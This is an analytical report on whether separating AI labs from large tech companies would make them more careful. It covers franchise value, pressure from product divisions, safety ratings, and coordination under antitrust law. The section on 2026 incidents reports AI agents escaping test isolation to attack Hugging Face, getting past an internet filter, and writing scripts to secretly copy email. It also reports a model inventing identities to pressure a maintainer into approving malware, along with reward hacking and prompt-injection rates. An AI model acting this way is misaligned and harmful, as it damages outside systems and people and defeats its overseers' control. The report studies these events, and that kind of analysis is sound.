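High franchise value does more to make a firm careful about accidents that a large company could pay for. If an accident causes $300 billion of damage, a court can make a $3 trillion company pay for all of it. A spun-off lab worth $50 billion would go bankrupt and leave its victims with most of the loss. The larger company therefore has more reason to prevent such an accident, if courts would hold it liable.

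A bad enough catastrophe could also destroy every lab, whoever caused it. A careful lab could then lose its future profits through someone else's carelessness, so those profits are worth less to it today and give it less reason to stay careful. Take a lab that earns $10 billion a year, with δ at 0.9, so that its future profits are worth $100 billion. If each of four rivals has a 5% chance every year of causing such a catastrophe, the lab has only an 81% chance of surviving its rivals' risks each year, and the same profits are worth about $37 billion. The lab's expected loss from taking a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe itself falls from $9 billion to less than $3 billion. A prudent bank can take over the customers of a reckless competitor that fails, but a careful lab gets no such reward if the catastrophe destroys the whole industry.

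### DeepMind with and without advertising money

Hillebrandt (2024), in *Should we break up Google DeepMind?*, started a debate about how cross-subsidies, in which one part of a company pays for another, affect an AI lab. His post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many contributors worry about AI risk. He wanted regulators to review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind and its 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI team, and to consider undoing them. His reasons were mainly market power, tax, privacy and national security, but several replies were about racing.

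One commenter argued that advertising money lets a lab be patient, because the lab can justify its cost with small improvements to search, advertising and phones, and with good publicity from its more abstract research. A spun-off DeepMind would have to find a business model to survive, which would probably make it more likely to race. The commenter acknowledged that Google also has far more money and data than a separate DeepMind would.

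Another commenter expected Google to rebuild its own team quickly and compete with DeepMind, and thought antitrust action would make companies more reluctant to meet to discuss slowing down. A third thought the technology giants were the ones pushing for speed, and that DeepMind and OpenAI could reach an agreement more easily than Google and Microsoft. Hillebrandt replied that a breakup might slow the industry at first and speed it up later, and that he was unsure of the overall effect on risk.

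Google's subsidy of DeepMind is well documented. Hillebrandt notes that Google wrote off about $1.5 billion that DeepMind owed it, and that nearly all of DeepMind's revenue came from other parts of Google. He also passes on an argument that dominance made the chipmaker Intel complacent and might do the same to Google, so separating Google from its advertising business might push it to invest more in AI. This could count against the split on safety grounds, since people who fear racing may prefer a complacent Google.

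Google did not behave like a patient lab after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called this disappointing and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. In April Google merged its two AI teams, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (quoted in Colbourn 2023, *Merger of DeepMind and Google Brain*). Two years later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card.

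Google was still making very large advertising profits throughout this period, but a rival's chatbot might now replace its search engine, and Google could spend those profits on moving faster. The replacement effect would predict this once an established product is under threat. However, the episode does not show that DeepMind would have been more careful as a separate company. OpenAI, which had no advertising business to support it, released its chatbot first.

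OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest existing equivalents to a spun-off DeepMind, and in 2026 both had substantial franchise value. Amazon paid $50 billion for about 5% of OpenAI, which implies a value of roughly $1 trillion. But OpenAI was burning cash, $45 billion according to a German investor page relaying The Information's reporting. Most of its value must therefore come from profits investors expect later, and a long delay could reduce those profits.

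Suppose OpenAI is worth $1 trillion. Waiting would cost it 5% of its value, or $50 billion, while rushing would add a 2% risk of ruin, an expected loss of $20 billion. OpenAI would rush, and it would still rush if it were worth twice as much, because both amounts would double. A high valuation makes a lab more careful only if the lab expects to lose a larger share of its value by rushing than by waiting.

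Anthropic's fixed commitments to pay for compute work somewhat like a debt, so Anthropic is in the position of the borrowers in Boyd and de Nicoló's model, who take more risk when their loans cost more. Vertical separation might therefore make labs more careful if it lowered the price of compute, and less careful if it raised the price.

Both independent labs nevertheless slowed down in 2026. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra while it was still burning cash, and Anthropic delayed a model despite its fixed costs. A lab without a wealthy parent company can evidently wait, at least while investors are willing to fund it. Neither company had to choose between a delay and running out of money. A lab spun off when investors were less willing might face that choice, and with little franchise value left to lose, it would have much the same reason to gamble as a failing bank.

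## Pressure from product divisions inside integrated companies

An integrated company funds its AI lab and also gives it internal customers. Managers of a search engine, an office suite or a social network plan launches around the lab's next model, and they usually bring in more money than the people who test it. A breakup could free the lab from these managers, but it could also leave the lab with outside customers and investors who want new models on schedule too.

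### How a product business hurries a model

Delaying a model costs a company more when its product divisions have revenue targets that depend on it. Suppose an extra week of testing costs a lab $20 million of its own sales, and five product divisions have each planned a feature that would earn $30 million a week. The delay would cost the company $170 million, and the safety team would have to persuade six sets of managers instead of one.

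The pressure grows when a rival threatens a product the company already sells, because the replacement effect no longer slows the company down. In early 2023, for example, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the search engine on its devices.

The parent company also controls the lab's compute and budget. If it gives chips to a product launch first, evaluators have to wait or run fewer tests. Staff incentives also favor product work, because companies tend to promote people for products that ship. In Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, one former Google employee said that managers discouraged work on fairness in machine learning as a distraction from "real work", and that it affected the employee's performance review.

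A flaw in a model does more harm when more people use it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million questions, and each user asks ten questions a day. A trial with 100,000 users would produce one dangerous answer a day. If the company put the same model into apps with two billion users, the model would produce 20,000 a day from the start, before anyone could learn from the first few.

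### DeepMind's bid for independence

In May 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for more autonomy, including a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, and that Google had ended the talks. The leaders reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build.

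Although the details of the talks come from unnamed people, DeepMind did remain a unit of Google. No model is known to have come out early because the talks failed, but the failure left DeepMind's freedom to set its own research direction dependent on Google's management, which could withdraw it.

### Bard and the merger with Google Brain

In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google's leaders declared a "code red", and Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise. Google scores products on several measures before release. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness, the company's term for reducing bias.

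Google employees who tested the chatbot Bard found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and its advice on scuba diving could kill. In February 2023, one of them called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. Google opened Bard to the public in March and called it an experiment.

Bloomberg documented the warnings from screenshots and internal documents. People familiar with the process also allege that Gennai overruled her own team's finding that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Gennai says she added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards. In both accounts, the reviewers could advise against the launch but could not stop it, and people from the product side helped decide.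 Some employees thought that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

After Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis ran the new unit with "strike teams", a method he had used to develop video games. Researchers moved onto shared code and worked towards set goals. This account comes from TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer. It is good evidence that Google directed its researchers towards products, but weak evidence about how well they tested those products.

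### Bing, the ethics team and the joint safety board

Microsoft had little to defend in search because its market share was tiny compared with Google's, and Fortune (2023) noted that even small gains could bring billions in advertising revenue. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to a limited group of users. Within days the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. In response, Microsoft capped the length of conversations. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

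A user in India had already described a similar exchange on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, in which they were told "you are irrelevant and doomed". *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) notes that Fortune could not verify the exchange, though Microsoft confirmed that it had tested a chat feature called Sydney in India. The complaint may never have reached the engineers who could have acted on it.

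In March the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. In a recording Platformer obtained, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its separate, central Office of Responsible AI but had fewer reviewers working close to the products.

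The most serious allegation is that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the board together in 2021 to review powerful models before release. The allegation comes from a New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft has said that the board reviewed GPT-4. It first denied that the India test used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared in April 2026. That confirmation does not cover the claim that Microsoft skipped the review, which rests on the New Yorker's interviews and documents and on similar accounts from people close to OpenAI's board.

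Microsoft also told Fortune (2023) and other outlets that the new Bing had been running GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI announced the model. OpenAI's testers had six months to test GPT-4. If they kept testing until the announcement, members of the public were using the model before testing ended.

This case matters for breakups because Microsoft did not own OpenAI. OpenAI had its own board and a formal share in safety reviews, but Microsoft, its largest customer, could still release OpenAI's model to the public.

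### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document listing what the company's chatbots were allowed to do. This included having romantic or sensual conversations with children, and giving false medical information if the chatbot said it was untrue. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples about children were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

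The cause is less certain. Reuters cited people who said Mark Zuckerberg had complained to product managers that they were moving too cautiously and that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. If the account is true, it is a clear example of product pressure, because Meta makes money when people spend time in its apps. However, the rules concerned what a chatbot may say, so they are weak evidence of whether Meta tests for dangerous capabilities.

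### More recent cases

DeepMind has since moved closer to Google's management. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become chair. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

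The managers' messages emphasised speed. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Pichai wrote "we have to accelerate all this work", and Kavukcuoglu that the unit must operate with "absolute intention and velocity". Even so, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had unveiled in May, missed three release dates, and Google had shelved it by October, according to United Daily News. The delays are poor evidence of caution, because some people inside Google blamed them partly on low morale. But they show that a public promise from the product side doesn't always force a release.

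xAI's chatbot, Grok, has posted racist messages, made sexual images of adults without their consent and generated explicit images of children, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Grok reaches people through the social network X, which Musk also owns. But nobody has shown that X's managers rushed the lab, and Musk could have chosen the same approach for an independent xAI.

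### When a large company is more careful

Google held back its chatbots before ChatGPT's release. Employees told Bloomberg that the company was cautious about the technology's power and about the ethics of adding it to search. Some Google engineers struggled to get access to its most advanced models and experimented with other companies' models instead. Engineers and product managers at Google often blamed the company's public commitment to ethics for its slowness.

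A large company also has other products that a scandal could damage. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $100 billion of its stock market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed Bard making a factual mistake about a telescope. Microsoft quickly withdrew a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after it began posting racist messages, and Scott later said the episode had pushed the company to solve such problems before trying again. In 2022 Microsoft published a 27-page standard for responsible AI. Semafor reported that its vice chairman, Brad Smith, said researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms of the new Bing before its release. Smaller companies may not have as many specialists.

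The weakness of this evidence is that the caution did not last. Google's leaders became more willing to take risks about a month after ChatGPT appeared, and they launched Bard six weeks after losing the $100 billion. Microsoft's reviewers did not prevent Sydney. Integrated companies seem to have been cautious while they had no close rival, so a breakup might remove useful caution in a market without close rivals, but it would remove less in the market of 2026.

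### Whether separation removes the pressure or moves it

OpenAI has many of the same problems without a parent company. Its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, lost both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in May 2024. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, but an unsigned summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, alleges that the team got 1 to 2%, often on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team, and later in 2024 it also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of advanced AI.

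Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, testified in 2026 that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. She testified for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and owns a competitor, xAI. Under questioning, she also said that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

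OpenAI's April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT is another example. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because users in trials liked it. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, so a breakup that only separated labs from cloud companies would leave this pressure in place.

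Staff may have stronger financial incentives at an independent lab. The value of a Google researcher's shares depends mostly on advertising, whereas the value of an OpenAI researcher's depends on OpenAI. Engineers told Nolan that some colleagues had left Google to get shares in rivals before those companies went public. Shares can also discourage criticism. OpenAI used to require departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. Fortune (2024) reported that the safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his shares so he could speak freely. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, but that the clause should not have existed.

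An independent board does not guarantee control either. Altman told OpenAI's board in 2022 that the joint committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI.

Investors can also write their interests into contracts. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted the company to keep its promise to help a safer rival that was close to building AGI. According to Tech Brew, his notes from the time indicate that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it a veto over any merger with such a rival. Amodei now runs a competitor, and Microsoft has never had occasion to use the veto. But if his notes are right, a minority investor could have blocked one of OpenAI's main safety commitments.

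AI labs also face pressure from rival companies. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini pushed OpenAI into its own "code red" in late 2025. Spinning off DeepMind would not remove this pressure on either lab.

OpenAI is an imperfect model for a spun-off lab, because Microsoft supplied its compute and used its models throughout these years. But a spin-off might well have a similar arrangement. When Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, Google invested in the company and became its cloud provider. Dean told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which he evidently found harder at Google. How free he is will depend partly on what Google can demand in return for its money and compute.

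A supply contract can recreate the original pressure almost exactly. If Google Search would lose $30 million for each week a new Gemini was late, it could ask an independent DeepMind to pay a penalty of up to that amount. At the full penalty, DeepMind would face the same cost of delay as before. It could refuse to sign, or sell to someone else, but a lab that has just lost its parent's money may not be able to bargain. The breakup would still help regulators, who can read a contract more easily than they can observe pressure from a manager.

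### Which separations would cut which channel

| Channel of pressure | Separation that would cut it | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue targets of other divisions | Moving the lab out of the company that owns the products | Supply contracts with delivery dates; the lab's own investors |
| Defence of an existing product | Separating the lab from that product, such as Gemini from Search | A long exclusive contract with the former parent |
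| Control of compute and budget | Separating the lab from both its parent's cloud and its parent's other businesses | A cloud supplier that is also a shareholder or major customer |
| Staff incentives | None of the proposals | Shares in a spun-off lab, which could make the incentive stronger |
| Distribution to billions on the first day | Barring labs from owning apps, if app owners then introduce models gradually | A deal that makes the lab's model the default in the former parent's products |

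Some breakups would leave most of these channels in place. If Google sold its cloud business but kept DeepMind, the lab would still serve Search and Android, and Google would still set its budget. If a court split OpenAI in two, each half would have its own chatbot and investors. Forcing cloud companies to sell their minority stakes in labs could remove their influence as investors, but it would not end their contracts with the labs.

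Barring labs from selling apps would affect independent labs as well as Google, and would cut the most channels at OpenAI. Even then, the Bing case suggests that the terms of supply matter as much as ownership. A breakup order could give the lab the final decision on when any customer may release the lab's model, and ban penalties for delays caused by safety tests. The joint safety board was meant to provide a similar check, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft for compute and was poorly placed to punish a breach. An order would therefore need to let a court or regulator enforce the terms.

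## Safety practices of integrated and independent developers compared

If product divisions push an integrated company's lab to release early, independent labs' published policies, tests and accident records should show more care. Anthropic and OpenAI, the main American independents, score higher than Google, Meta and xAI on two public ratings, but Google is close behind OpenAI. The gap between independent and integrated companies almost disappears when the comparison includes Chinese and European developers.

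### Two ratings and how they work

The broader rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a survey.

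Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six domains, using the American scale on which an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit research group SaferAI, looks only at published safety frameworks. It scores twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Scores for identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process count equally. The median was 18%, and a company that copied the best practice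 among the twelve on every criterion would reach only 51%. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

The last two columns of the table give the index's grades for information sharing and risk assessment, which cover documentation and outside testing, among other things. The framework names come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an unscored review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

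| Company | Type | Index score, July 2026 | SaferAI score | Safety framework | Documentation and openness | Risk assessment, including outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | B+; publishes its models' system prompts and intended behaviour | C+; promises third-party audits |
| OpenAI | Independent | 2.28 (C) | 33% | Preparedness Framework | B-; system card for GPT-6.2, none for GPT-4.1 | C+; wide range of outside testers |
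| Google | Integrated | 2.01 (C) | 20% | Frontier Safety Framework | B-; model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks late | C+ |
| Meta | Integrated | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | Frontier AI Framework | D+ | D+; pays outsiders who find flaws linked to catastrophic risks |
| xAI | Integrated | 0.65 (F) | 16% | Risk Management Framework | D; no model card with Grok 4 | D-; no tests of AI research ability |
| Microsoft | Integrated | Not graded | 18% | Frontier Governance Framework | Not graded | Not graded |
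| Amazon | Integrated | Not graded | 18% | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Not graded | Not graded |
| Z.ai (China) | Independent | 0.88 (D-) | Not scored | None published | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Integrated | 0.87 (D-) | Not scored | None published | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | Independent | 0.47 (F) | Not scored | None published | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | Independent | 0.33 (F) | Not scored | None published | D- | F |

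### Differences between the groups and within them

Among the five American companies in the index, the two independents average 2.47 points and the three integrated companies 1.33. Among all nine companies, the five independents average 1.32 and the four integrated companies 1.21, and each group's average rank is exactly fifth.

The American comparison is more relevant to breakups, because the proposals target American companies, but it covers only five firms. If ownership made no difference and the scores were in random order, the two independent firms would still rank in the top two one time in ten.

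Scores also vary widely within each group. Google is 0.27 points behind OpenAI, a smaller gap than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, and 1.36 points ahead of xAI. In SaferAI's scoring, the four independents average 21.5% and the eight integrated companies 17.9%. The independents range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian lab that mostly serves businesses. The highest-scoring integrated company is G42, an Emirati group whose framework SaferAI helped write.

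Ownership would most plausibly affect governance, since a lab inside a larger company ultimately answers to that company's executives. In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic scores 49% for governance and OpenAI 35%, against 24% for Microsoft, 15% for Meta and 11% for Google. Only Anthropic documents a position similar to a dedicated risk executive. The index's reviewers likewise found it unclear who at Google could stop a release without top executives' agreement.

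However, they criticised OpenAI because its leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Two small independents, Cohere and the coding company Magic, score 7% and 10% for governance. Independence seems to make clear safety governance possible, but not much more likely.

The Future of Life Institute reports that both integrated developers (Google DeepMind and Meta) and independent ones (Anthropic and OpenAI) have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The latest revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) loosened the company's pledge. The policy also sets rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access.

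### What the ratings reward

Both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish. The five companies that answered the index's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) also received the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also gives the reviewers more to credit, and taking part in the survey is one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that it can't always tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It could not assess how well companies protect their models' weights, because they rarely publish that information.

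Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, told the AFP news agency that the institute's method did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

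Stelling and colleagues warn that a written commitment isn't evidence of practice. They cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Their scoring can also miss weak standards, since a company gets credit for setting a danger threshold even if it is much too high.

Outside tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the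 top seven places.

Google came first on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. Google may have put more effort into prompt injection because its models handle people's email and search results, in which case owning products would have improved one kind of safety. The reward hacking results, which appear to favor the independents, compare their strongest models with one from Google's lighter Flash line.

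### Models that reached real systems in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a different kind of evidence, because they involved actual failures. They occurred at two independent and two integrated companies.

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could break into computers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

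Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network only on 19 July. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July and published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own reports the same day.

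OpenAI's later record is mixed. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, and that the company had disclosed this by 25 September. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them.

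On 28 September, Transluce, an outside research lab, reported another possible case, in which AI agents tried and failed to hack a Canadian government archive in May and June. Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, but they resembled activity it had already attributed to the company's agents. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

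On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest breach happened in April, so it went unreported for at least three months. One of the models, Mythos 5, produced malicious software that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Ten days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers in a separate case, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

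In October Anthropic described two episodes from the summer. In one, a smaller Anthropic model that was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site on 18 July. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic disclosed the episode 12 weeks later.

In the other episode, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malware. Anthropic's review found the model very hard to stop, even after the company told it that it was dealing with real people. Outside testing created the danger in this case, so a developer that invites more testers may have more accidents to report.

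Meta disclosed in August the break-in it blamed on a misconfigured test, and Google disclosed one by a Gemini model between July and September, according to KTVU. The delay before disclosure is unclear in both cases.

xAI does not appear among the companies that KTVU lists. This is weak evidence that its models behave better, since the index's reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team there and a company that does not check its records will not find incidents in them.

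The number of incidents is therefore a poor basis for comparing companies. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents. Suppose two labs' agents each break out once in every 100,000 test runs. One lab makes a million runs, checks them all and finds ten incidents. The other makes 500,000 runs, checks a fifth of them and finds one. The more thorough lab then looks ten times as dangerous, although both labs' agents break out at the same rate.

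The incidents seem to have resulted mainly from how labs test their most capable agents, which all four companies were doing with inadequate barriers. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described several cases in detail, which may mean that independent developers are more open, test agents more, or both.

### Why the comparison can't isolate ownership

The independent developers differ from the integrated companies in other ways that could explain their higher scores. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted a more cautious company, and they have attracted staff who share that aim. Anthropic might well have scored highest under any owner that left its founders in charge.

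The independent developers are also only partly independent, because cloud companies own shares in them. If those companies pressure the labs they invest in, both groups face some of that pressure, so the comparison will understate the effect of ownership.

More capable models also attract more outside scrutiny. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the American government asked for time to assess it. The Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of the model's release in June. The government stepped in because of what these models could do, and would presumably have done the same if Google had built them.

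xAI comes closest to a natural experiment, because it changed owner. Its index grade fell from D in December 2025 to F in July 2026, and SpaceX took it over between the two editions. But xAI's record was already poor. Stelling and colleagues note that it removed specific danger thresholds from the final version of its framework in August 2025. The 2026 index also added indicators for serious incidents and military use, which could have lowered xAI's grade whoever owned it. Elon Musk controlled the company before and after the takeover, so its leadership hardly changed.

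Scores can also change substantially without a change of owner. Google gained 0.25 points and Meta 0.26 over their scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, while Anthropic gained 0.02. Google's gain in one year was almost as large as its remaining gap with OpenAI.

### Evidence that would isolate it

The most useful evidence would come from several labs changing owners at different times, compared with similar labs that did not. Jiang and colleagues could estimate the effect of competition on banks because American states opened their markets in different years. AI has too few labs for such a study, but even one court-ordered spin-off of DeepMind would be more informative than the xAI takeover, because a court would impose the change and DeepMind's leaders could stay the same. Researchers could track DeepMind's testing time, share of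 compute for safety and delays before and after the split, and compare them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic over the same period.

Researchers would need comparable measurements from before the split, and outside auditors may soon be able to provide them. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). OpenAI has also agreed to let some form of outside evaluator work inside the company, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. If auditors at every company recorded incidents per million test runs and the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, researchers could compare integrated and independent labs without relying on what each company chooses to publish.

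Researchers could use Google's records to test the effect of product pressure without a breakup. If Google consistently tests Gemini models scheduled for launch in Search or Android for less time than equally capable models without a launch date, the product divisions are probably responsible, since founders, country and parent company are the same for both. Finding no difference would weaken the case that separating the lab from those products would make the lab more careful.

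## Safety coordination and antitrust law when there are more developers

The accidents of 2026 happened at both independent and integrated companies, and several of these companies' leaders responded by saying that the industry should slow down together. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less, about a quarter as much as a common rule in Gan's model. But a joint slowdown becomes harder to agree on as the number of labs rises, and in the United States it may be illegal.

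### The arithmetic of restraint

When N labs promise one another to keep to a common pace, each has to watch all the others, which makes N(N−1)/2 pairs. Two labs form one pair, three form three and six form fifteen. An outside evaluator that every lab trusted would reduce this work, because six labs would need only six links to the evaluator.

Breaking the promise also pays better when there are more labs. Economists usually show this with a price cartel. N firms sell the same product at a high price and share the profit equally, so each gets 1/N of it in every period. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period, and then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If δ is again the discount factor, now for one period instead of a year, a loyal firm's profits are worth (1/N)/(1−δ) and a cheat's are worth 1. The cartel therefore holds only if

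δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

A period here is the time the other firms need to notice cheating and respond, so slower detection lowers δ. The last column of the table shows how slow detection can be if a lab values a dollar next year at 50 cents today, perhaps because it expects one company to have won the market by then.

| Labs | Pairs to monitor | Lowest δ at which restraint holds | Longest delay before rivals respond |
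|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0.50 | 12 months |
| Three | 3 | 0.67 | 7 months |
| Six | 15 | 0.83 | 3 months |

If labs valued next year's dollar at 90 cents, even six of them could tolerate a delay of about 21 months. The number of labs therefore matters most when they are impatient or can hide what they are doing. Competition authorities welcome additional firms because they make cartels harder to sustain.

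The result only partly applies to the pace of development, because a lab that goes faster than the common pace wins some of its rivals' customers but rarely all of them. The more general condition for restraint is δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P), where C is what a lab earns per period when everyone keeps the pace, D is what it earns in the period when it cheats, and P is what it earns per period once everyone is racing. If these are 10, 15 and 8, restraint needs a δ of at least 0.71, however many labs there are. Extra labs matter only if they change these amounts, for example by giving a lab that cheats more customers to win. If racing caused accidents that cut P to 5, a δ of 0.5 would be enough.

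A common pace is harder to keep than a common price for two other reasons. Customers see a price cut at once, but a rival may not learn of a secret training run until the model comes out. A price-cutter's gains also end when the price war begins, while a lab that uses its stronger model to speed up its research may keep its lead for good, and the other labs could then do little to punish it.

### Five conditions for cooperation

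Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI, describe the choice between two companies that can each cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. They list five things that make a company more willing to cooperate:

- *High trust*: it thinks the other company is likely to cooperate (probability p).
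- *Shared upside*: it gains a lot if both cooperate (payoff a).
- *Low exposure*: it loses little if it cooperates and the other defects (payoff b).
- *Low advantage*: it gains little by defecting while the other cooperates (payoff c).
- *Shared downside*: it does badly if both defect (payoff d).

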